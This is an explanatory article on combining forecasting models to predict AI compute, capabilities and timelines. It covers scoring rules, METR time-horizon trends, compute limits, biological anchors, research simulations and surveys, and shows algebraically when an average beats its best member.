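# Combining forecasting models to predict AI capabilities and timelines: when a combination beats the best single model

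## What it means to beat the best single model

A combined forecast is a single prediction computed from several others, most often by averaging them. Economists average the growth forecasts of different institutions, and meteorologists average the storm tracks of different weather models. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) can do the same with projections of computing power, of test scores or of the date when AI will match human workers. In this context, a forecasting model is any method that turns data and assumptions into a prediction, such as a trend line, a simulation or a survey of experts. The models in a combination are called its members.

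Whether a combination beats the best single model depends on what "best" means. An average of several models reliably has a smaller error than the typical model in it, and often a smaller error than the model one would have picked in advance. It beats the model that turns out best once the outcome is known only if the models' errors are similar enough in size and different enough in direction.

### Origins

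Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates in 1818, but concluded that he could not use it without knowing how the errors were distributed. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) counts this among the field's early precursors. In a better-known example, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition in 1906, and the median guess was within nine pounds of the actual weight (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). In 1924 the psychologist Kate Gordon asked people to rank objects by weight. One person's ranking had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, but the correlation rose to 0.68 when she averaged the rankings of five people and 0.94 when she averaged fifty. Psychologists debated this result for about twenty years before concluding that it was a statistical effect and did not involve group psychology.

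The modern literature starts with *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), by Bates and Granger. They observed that statisticians and businessmen with two forecasts of the same event usually tried to find out which was better and discarded the other. Bates and Granger thought this unwise because the discarded forecast nearly always holds some information that the chosen one lacks. It may draw on different variables or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, with weights based on each set's past errors, and showed that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either. But they noted that a combination need not improve on the better forecast when the two differ only in the assumed relationship.

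Twenty years later, Clemen reviewed more than 200 works and found almost unanimous evidence that combining forecasts made them more accurate. A plain average often did as well as elaborate weighting. Some statisticians objected that combining meant admitting that one cannot build a correctly specified model, and that a single model using all the members' information should do better than the combination. Clemen agreed in theory but doubted that the point mattered much in practice, since more complicated models had not reliably forecast better than simple ones. He left open the question of why the simple average performed so well.

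### Hindsight and advance

"More accurate" needs a comparison, and the usual ones are easy to confuse. In the invented example below, three forecasting models predict a yearly quantity for four years. The number in brackets is the size of the error.

| Year | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 (1) | 111 (11) | 94 (6) | 102 (2) |
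| 2 | 120 | 112 (8) | 122 (2) | 135 (15) | 123 (3) |
| 3 | 150 | 160 (10) | 143 (7) | 150 (0) | 151 (1) |
| 4 | 180 | 181 (1) | 171 (9) | 194 (14) | 182 (2) |
| Total miss | | 20 | 29 | 35 | 8 |

Model A is the most accurate in year 1, B in year 2, C in year 3 and A again in year 4. The average ranks second every year, but its total error over the four years is 8, compared with 20 for the best of the three models.

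In each of the four years, the best single model beats the average. These winning forecasts miss by 1, 2, 0 and 1, or 4 in total, but nobody could have picked them without knowing the outcomes. A forecaster who used the previous year's winner would have chosen A in year 2, B in year 3 and C in year 4, and missed by 8, 7 and 14, or 29 in total. A forecaster who used the model with the best record so far would have chosen A in all three years and missed by 8, 10 and 1, or 19 in total. The average missed by 6 in total over the same three years.

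"The best model in hindsight" can mean the winner of each round or the winner over the whole record, and neither is known when the forecast is due. A forecaster has to pick a model in advance, and how good that model is depends on the rule for picking it.

The example favours the average because the models err on both sides of the outcome every year, so their misses partly cancel. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, notes that real forecasts almost always have positively correlated errors, often strongly so. He illustrates the favourable case with forecasts of 40 and 60 and an outcome of 50, where each forecast misses by 10 and their average is exact. If the forecasts are 60 and 70 instead, the average misses by 15, which is the mean of the two separate misses. An equal-weight average can never miss by more than the mean of its members' misses.

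The guarantee covers only the comparison with the typical member. Armstrong collected 30 comparisons that tested equal-weight combinations on outcomes the forecasters had not yet seen. The combinations beat the typical member in all 30, by 3 to 24 per cent, with a mean of 12.5 per cent. They only sometimes beat the most accurate member.

Picking the best model in advance is hard because rankings do not always last. Among the studies Armstrong reviewed, one ranked 12 American econometric services and found that those near the top in 1971 tended to be near the bottom in 1972. Another, of British models from 1962 to 1967, found no tendency for one year's best to do well in the next. The case nearest to AI is a study by Meade and Islam of seven curve-fitting methods on 47 sets of data about the spread of technologies. The combination was more accurate than the model with the best fit to past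 data in 77 per cent of forecasts. This is evidence only against picking the model that best fits past data. Spyros Makridakis found, on 111 time series, that methods which had done better in earlier tests also did better in later ones. Still, Timmermann reports in *Forecast Combinations* that studies have frequently found that combinations forecast better on average than the model that looked best beforehand.

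Hibon and Evgeniou (2005) tested this distinction most directly in *To combine or not to combine*, using the 3,003 time series of the M3-competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. When they picked the best single forecasts and the best combinations by their accuracy on the outcomes themselves, the single forecasts did as well as the combinations. When they instead used a criterion that a forecaster could apply beforehand, the chosen combinations were significantly more accurate than the chosen single forecasts, and their accuracy varied less. They concluded that the advantage of combining is a lower risk of ending up with a bad forecast.

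Some weighting schemes aim only to match the best member without knowing beforehand which it is, so they succeed if they come close to the model that turns out to be best. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) discusses one such scheme, an algorithm called AFTER, and contrasts it with the simple average, which can do better than every member in the right circumstances.

### Measuring the error

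Which model is best also depends on how one measures error. A point forecast is a single number. Its absolute error is its distance from the outcome, and its squared error is that distance multiplied by itself. Model A's forecast for year 2 was 112 and the outcome was 120, so the absolute error is 8 and the squared error is 64. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one miss of 10 adds as much to the total squared error as a hundred misses of 1.

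The best forecast depends on whether it is scored by absolute or squared error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that some AI milestone is 5 years away and a 40 per cent chance that it is 55 years away. The median, 5 years, has the lowest expected absolute error, while the mean, 25 years, has the lowest expected squared error. Two people with these same beliefs could therefore publish dates 20 years apart because they used different measures.

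*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how badly the choice of error measure can distort a ranking of forecasters. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the price and forecast its true mean each day, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the measure beforehand or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median.

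A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, or spreads probability over a range of possible values. For a yes-or-no event, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

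In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so his original scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. His example has ten forecasts of rain, which score 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30 per cent each time would have scored 0.42. But the 30 per cent was known only afterwards, and forecasting 20 per cent, based on climate records, would have scored 0.44, so hindsight can affect even the choice of benchmark.

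The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Written as a penalty, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores 0.36. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 1 per cent, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 0.1 per cent, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9, and at zero the logarithmic penalty is infinite. One surprise can therefore change which model in a combination has the best logarithmic score without changing the ranking by Brier score.

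Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70 per cent and 0.30 from saying 100 per cent.

The continuous ranked probability score measures the accuracy of a distribution over dates. It takes the Brier score of the question "has it happened yet?" at every moment and adds up the scores over time. Suppose a forecaster puts half the probability on the start of 2030 and half on the start of 2040, and the event comes at the start of 2034. The forecast probability that the event has happened is 50 per cent throughout the decade, which is wrong by 0.5 at every moment, so the score is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 years. If the forecaster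 names a single date with certainty, the score is the absolute error.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of cases. Otherwise, a forecaster can look skilled in a ranking by answering easier questions.

### Why AI forecasting is a hard case

All of this requires a record of outcomes, and for AI that record is short. If eight forecasting models with no skill each answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one has a perfect record after three questions. After twenty questions, the chance is below one in 100,000. When the record is short, a forecaster who uses it to pick the best model in advance may be picking the luckiest one.

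The record is thinner for some forecasting targets than for others. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026, partly to see whether training compute could be used to forecast ability. He measured ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a training-compute estimate and a time horizon. The measurements are also not independent of one another, since 73 per cent of the quantitative results in the audit came from a single programme run by the evaluation organisation METR.

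The largest questions have no outcomes yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. If a model predicts 2047, its users may wait two decades to learn how good it was, long after making the decisions they wanted it for. Forecasts of test scores resolve sooner, but leading tests often saturate within about two years, meaning that AI systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The track record of forecasts on such a test therefore stops growing at about the time it becomes long enough to be useful.

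The measures used to score forecasts also change. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that its original time-horizon tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so the organisation had to extend them. Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, and *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the estimated pace of progress rose with the change. Costa compared the seven systems measured on both versions and found that the gaps between them are wider on the new one. Where one system's horizon was double another's on the old version, it is about 2.3 times as long on the new. With only seven systems, the exact figure is uncertain, and the data are compatible with almost no widening. But a forecaster who had projected the old trend perfectly could seem to have predicted too little progress when scored on the new version.

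Definitions of the final target differ by far more. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two descriptions sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart. Averaging them as if they were forecasts of the same event would give a date in 2081, which is not a forecast of either event.

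## How AI compute, capabilities and timelines are forecast

AI forecasters can combine six main kinds of forecast. Two extend a measured trend, either in the length of task that AI systems can complete or in their test scores. Biological anchors compare the computation that AI developers can afford with the computation in a brain or in evolution. Semi-informative priors use little more than the number of years in which researchers have tried and failed to build advanced AI. Simulations model AI research, including the help that researchers get from AI. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect people's judgements.

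Some forecasting models predict compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Others predict capabilities, such as a test score, or timelines, meaning the dates of milestones.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours, because AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

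To measure the horizon, METR first times people on a set of tasks. The 2025 set had 170, mostly in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones is eight hours' work to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. The people are professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. An AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

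log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, which is a 50 per cent chance. In the 2025 results, the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. If it is five times shorter, a system with a two-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks and, on the same curve, about 36 per cent of four-hour tasks. These are averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

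The forecast comes from a second fit. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each system's release date and drew a straight line through the points, from GPT-2 in 2019 (2 seconds) to o3 in 2025 (110 minutes). The slope corresponds to one doubling every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. To turn a target into a date, one counts the doublings still to go:

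date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The paper's target was 167 hours, about a month of human work. Reaching it from o3's 110 minutes takes 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each, which gives December 2028. The paper's central estimate was later, mid-2029, because it extrapolated from the trend line and o3 was above that line.

The weakest assumption is that the past rate will continue, and it is not obvious which period to measure that rate over. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks and found that the doubling time depends heavily on the first year included. The table applies each of METR's doubling times to the same starting point, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

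| AI systems in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The newest measurements support the faster rates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public AI systems on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, horizons would reach 167 hours in nine or ten months, around September 2027.

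METR uses an exponential curve because that curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An S-shaped curve would allow for an eventual slowdown, but the data show no slowdown yet, so small changes in the data would hugely change the curve's estimated ceiling.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR's 228-task set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set were unreliable. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) described how this affects a forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she started from a five-hour horizon and a little less than two doublings a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. By March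 METR had measured about 12 hours for the next system, Claude Opus 4.6, and she thought her forecast was much too low. But the 95 per cent interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

A doubling of the time horizon may represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. They do not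 dispute the exponential growth, since release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. But GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about an hour, so much of the growth between those two systems was within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small improvement in capability lengthens the horizon considerably.

The tasks may also not resemble real work. Kwa and colleagues tested AI systems on a few of METR's own programming jobs and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. Using the maintainers' times instead would make the horizon on those jobs 5 to 18 times shorter, which at one doubling every 207 days delays the forecast date for any target by 1.3 to 2.4 years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues from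 OpenAI's internal data that the length of real task its AI systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. If he is right, the extrapolation has the wrong growth rate as well as the wrong level, and the error in the forecast date is larger for more distant targets.

### Curves fitted to test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI systems. The simplest way to forecast a benchmark score is to fit a curve to past scores over time and extend it. A score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so forecasters often use an S-shaped logistic curve, which is a straight line in the log-odds of the score. Suppose the best score rises from 20 per cent to 50 and then to 80 in successive years. A straight line through these scores gives 110 per cent for the next year, while the logistic curve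 gives 94. Some forecasters use training compute instead of the date, to predict the score from a training run of a given size. They then need a compute forecast to predict when such a run will happen.

The weak point of a single-benchmark forecast is that the benchmark eventually saturates. A composite index gets around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Like METR's curve, it draws on item-response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test questions at the same time. In its basic form,

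log-odds of a correct answer = slope × (ability of the AI system − difficulty of the test)

The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores. If some AI systems have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, so the scale can continue after the old test has saturated. The forecaster then fits a trend to the ability of the leading systems over time and extends it.

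Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can include so many benchmarks because it is not tied to an outside measure such as human working time, but that this also makes it harder to interpret. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score. A forecast of the index's value therefore needs a second step to estimate what AI systems at that value can do. This step is the weakest part of the method because it usually relies on a short record of how index values have correlated with some other quantity.

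The rate of progress can also change. METR spent 11 weeks at the AI developer Anthropic in 2026 and examined the company's own benchmark index. It found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A straight line fitted to the earlier period would have predicted about half the progress that followed. METR cautioned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

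### Compute and the smallest limit

Several forecasting models need a projection of compute, and compute forecasts contain some estimates that should not be averaged, even though they may seem suitable for it. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates how large a training run each of four limits would allow by 2030, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. One of these limits is latency, the minimum time each training step takes no matter how many chips share the work.

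| Limit | Largest training run, central estimate (FLOP) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A training run has to stay within all four limits, so the forecast is the smallest of the four central estimates, the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that power allows. That is about 10,000 times the compute Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4. The average of the four estimates is about 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 40 times more than power allows. If the latency estimate were ten times higher, the average would rise to about 75 × 10³⁰ FLOP, but the largest feasible run would stay the same.

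Averaging makes sense when two forecasters estimate the same limit. If one expects enough power for 10²⁹ FLOP and another expects enough for 3 × 10²⁹, their errors may partly cancel. The right order is to combine the estimates of each limit first and then take the smallest result.

Uncertainty lowers the estimate a little further. There is a 50 per cent chance that power will allow a run larger than its median. Suppose chips and data each have a 90 per cent chance of allowing a run of that size, latency certainly allows it, and the limits are independent. The chance that all four allow it is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40 per cent, so the median for the largest feasible run is below the median for power, the lowest of the four.

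When the estimates are dates, the corresponding rule is to take the latest. A review of timeline forecasts by Epoch AI describes a model of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of an entire human brain. The model has separate distributions for the dates when hardware, funding, brain scans and neuroscience will be sufficient, and in each simulated future, emulation arrives on the latest of the four dates. The median arrival date is 2064. The review criticizes the model for treating the four dates as independent, because fast progress in scanning would probably speed up neuroscience.

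More recent work attributes less of the expected progress to compute. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. METR also saw no sign that compute, data or algorithms would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute to slow in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A forecaster who accepts both findings cannot predict capabilities from the size of training runs alone.

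### Biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. According to Epoch AI's review, the first input is a set of "anchors", which are estimates of the computation nature needed to produce general intelligence. One anchor is the computation in a human brain over a lifetime, and another is the total computation in the evolution that led to the brain. Others are estimates of the compute needed to train an AI system with as many parameters as the brain or the genome. Cotra weighted the anchors to get a single probability distribution over the compute required.

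The second half of the model projects the compute that developers can afford. It multiplies the growth in spending, the growth in computation per dollar and the gain from more efficient algorithms. In an invented example, spending doubles every year, computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4, and algorithms become twice as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 2 = 5.6 a year. At that rate, developers could afford a million times today's effective compute in about eight years and a trillion times in about sixteen. Real spending could not keep doubling for that long, so growth would slow in the later years.

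The output is a distribution over dates, with a median of 2052 and an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Two years later Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that less capable AI would count as transformative.

The weakest assumption is that brains or evolution can be used to estimate how much compute machine learning needs. The estimates run from 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor, a gap of 37 years at the growth rate in the example above. A better projection of chip prices would do little to narrow that gap. The median depends largely on the weights given to the anchors, which are a matter of judgement. The model therefore already combines several estimates before anyone averages it with other models.

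### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson deliberately excludes what current AI systems can do from his model. He starts from a belief someone might reasonably have held when AI research began. He then treats the history of the field as a series of trials and updates that belief on the fact that all of them have failed so far.

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. If a process has failed n times in a row and one knows nothing else about it, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds. For the very first trial that is 1/2, which is absurd for AI, since nobody should have expected a half chance of success in the first year. Davidson's generalization lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability p. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

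1 / (n + 1/p)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

Suppose the trials are calendar years starting in 1956, when AI became a field of research. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. Laplace's rule then gives a 20 per cent chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. If the first-trial probability is instead set at 1 in 100, the chance is 9 per cent. At 1 in 300 it is 4 per cent, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 1.5 per cent. The starting date can also matter. If the trials begin in 2000, Laplace's rule gives 43 per cent, but the figure for 1 in 300 rises only to 5 per cent, because 20 or 64 failures are weak evidence against something already so unlikely.

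Davidson also considered defining a trial by an amount of research work instead of a calendar year, and a trial could also be defined by an amount of compute. Both inputs have grown quickly, so these versions put more trials into recent and coming years than the version that counts years. According to Epoch AI's review, the full model gives a 6 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 11 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2100.

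The choice of p is the weakest part of the model, because the data can hardly correct it. Someone who starts with 1 in 1,000 would need about a thousand failed years before the failures mattered as much as the starting belief. The model also gives the same answer after the same number of failed trials, whether AI systems are stuck or improving every month. It is a reasonable starting point for someone with no other information, but by late 2026 a great deal is available.

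### Simulating AI research

Trend lines leave out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, builds simulations that include it. In these simulations, AI systems that write code let researchers run experiments faster, which leads to better algorithms and then to more capable AI systems. Later, AI also takes over "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running.

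The simulation's main inputs are compute, the research workforce and how much AI helps. It combines compute and algorithmic progress into effective compute, which doubles when a new algorithm needs half the computation. It also requires an estimate of how much effective compute each milestone takes. One early milestone is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Each run draws values for the uncertain inputs from probability distributions, and many runs together give a distribution over dates.

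The original version used METR's time horizon to find the effective compute needed for an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the weaknesses of this approach huge. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. If every doubling takes six months, ten take 60 months. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, ten take 39 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the one parameter that controls this could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures simulation has 33 parameters, compared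 with 8 in METR's alternative.

In August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters added two other ways of setting the threshold. One uses revenue, and the other, their favourite, uses coding uplift, which is how many times as fast software engineers work with AI as without it. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles, and extend that trend until the uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the uplift minus one doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in eighteen months.

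The current forecast dates from November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic's overall rate of progress was about twice its historical level, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their simulation, made less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4 per cent.

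In response, they kept the simulation as it was and discarded the runs that did not match the new estimate. They also tried several simpler extrapolations. Each method forecast when AI would become a superhuman researcher, which is roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
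|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extended at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much faster AI makes them | mid-2028 |

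The simulation's median moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. After weighing all this, all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

The February date is less certain than the narrow spread in the table suggests. Filtering the runs against new evidence makes sense if the simulation is roughly right and only some of its inputs were off. But when a model gave the observed result a chance of under 4 per cent, the model itself may be wrong, and the runs that survive the filter are ones to which it assigned a low probability. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion.

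The evidence for the 1.7 is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying they were proprietary and could help competitors. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought forecasts had moved in the right direction, towards earlier dates, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thought forecasters should have made a large part of the change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

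The weakest assumption in a simulation with feedback is how much each gain in research speed increases the next. A small error in this assumption grows with each cycle, whereas a slightly wrong slope in a trend line makes the forecast date somewhat early or late.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The last kind of forecast comes from asking people. A survey may ask for the year by which an event is 50 per cent likely to have happened, or for the probability that it happens by a certain year. The organisers fit a curve through each person's answers to get a full distribution, then combine the distributions. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts invited people who had published at two leading AI conferences to take its survey, and 738 of them, or 17 per cent, answered. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, anyone can enter a distribution and revise it at any time. Eight members of Samotsvety,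 a small team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests, gave their own dates for an AI system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test.

Epoch AI's review compared these forecasts with the explicit models on equal terms, using figures from about 2022, but the definitions of the target differ.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
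| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |

People forecasting by judgement can use evidence that no formal model includes, and they can revise their forecasts quickly. By February 2024 the Metaculus median was 2031. The weakest assumption is that the people asked have some insight into the question. Publishing machine-learning papers does not obviously help anyone predict events decades away, and a good record on questions that resolve within a year may not carry over to such distant events. With a response rate of 17 per cent, the sample may also be skewed, for example if researchers who expect AI soon are more likely to answer.

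The people who give judgement-based forecasts read the models, so their judgement is not a separate source of evidence in the way a new measurement would be. Samotsvety moved its dates considerably earlier in an update, largely because the team had shifted its trust from models like Davidson's to models like Cotra's. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts from November 2026 are also judgements, which its team made by looking at their own simulation and the extrapolations beside it. Averaging Samotsvety's median with the one from biological anchors counts Cotra's assumptions twice, once directly and once through their influence on Samotsvety.

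## When an average has a smaller error than its best member

School algebra is enough to work out how much an average gains over its members, and when it beats the best of them. The derivations below use squared error because it is easier to work with than absolute error. The arrival dates in the worked examples are invented.

### The members' spread

Suppose three forecasting models predict when some AI milestone will arrive, and it arrives in 2033.

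| Model | Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 9 | 25 |
| B | 2034 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2041 | 64 | 36 |
| Mean | 2035 | 24.7 | 20.7 |

The average forecast, 2035, misses by 2 years, so its squared error is 4. This is exactly the difference between the two means in the last row. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, built their analysis of averaged neural networks on this relationship, which holds for any kind of forecast:

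squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the members' mean squared distance from their average. The formula follows from writing each member's error as E + d, where E is the error of the average and d is the member's distance from the average. The square of this is E² + 2Ed + d². The distances above and below the average cancel, so the mean of d is zero and the middle term disappears when the squares are averaged over all members. The members' mean squared error is therefore E² plus the spread. The formula also holds for an average with unequal weights that sum to one, as long as the mean squared error and the spread use the same weights.

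Since the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the members' squared errors. The two are equal only if all members make the same forecast.

Forecasters can calculate the spread before they know the outcome, and the members' mean squared error can't be smaller than the spread. The square root of the mean squared error gives the members' typical error in years. In the example, a spread of 20.7 means the three models' typical error had to be at least 4.5 years, whatever the arrival date. A small spread doesn't guarantee that the models are accurate. If all three had predicted 2041, the spread would have been zero and all three would have been eight years late.

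The average in the example did not beat model B, which missed by 1 year. An average beats its best member only when the spread is larger than the gap between the members' mean squared error and the best member's squared error. Here the gap is 23.7 and the spread is 20.7.

Winter and Nychka (2009), in *Forecasting skill of model averages*, give a real example that meets this condition in one comparison but not in another. They compared 19 global climate models with the observed average winter temperatures of western, central and eastern North America from 1970 to 1999, then repeated the comparison without the most accurate model. The table gives the results in squared degrees Celsius. Its first two rows are calculated from the errors they list for each model.

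| | All 19 models | 18 models, without the best |
|---|---|---|
| Members' mean squared error | 2.96 | 3.12 |
| Spread | 2.57 | 2.67 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Squared error of the best member | 0.08 | 0.47 |

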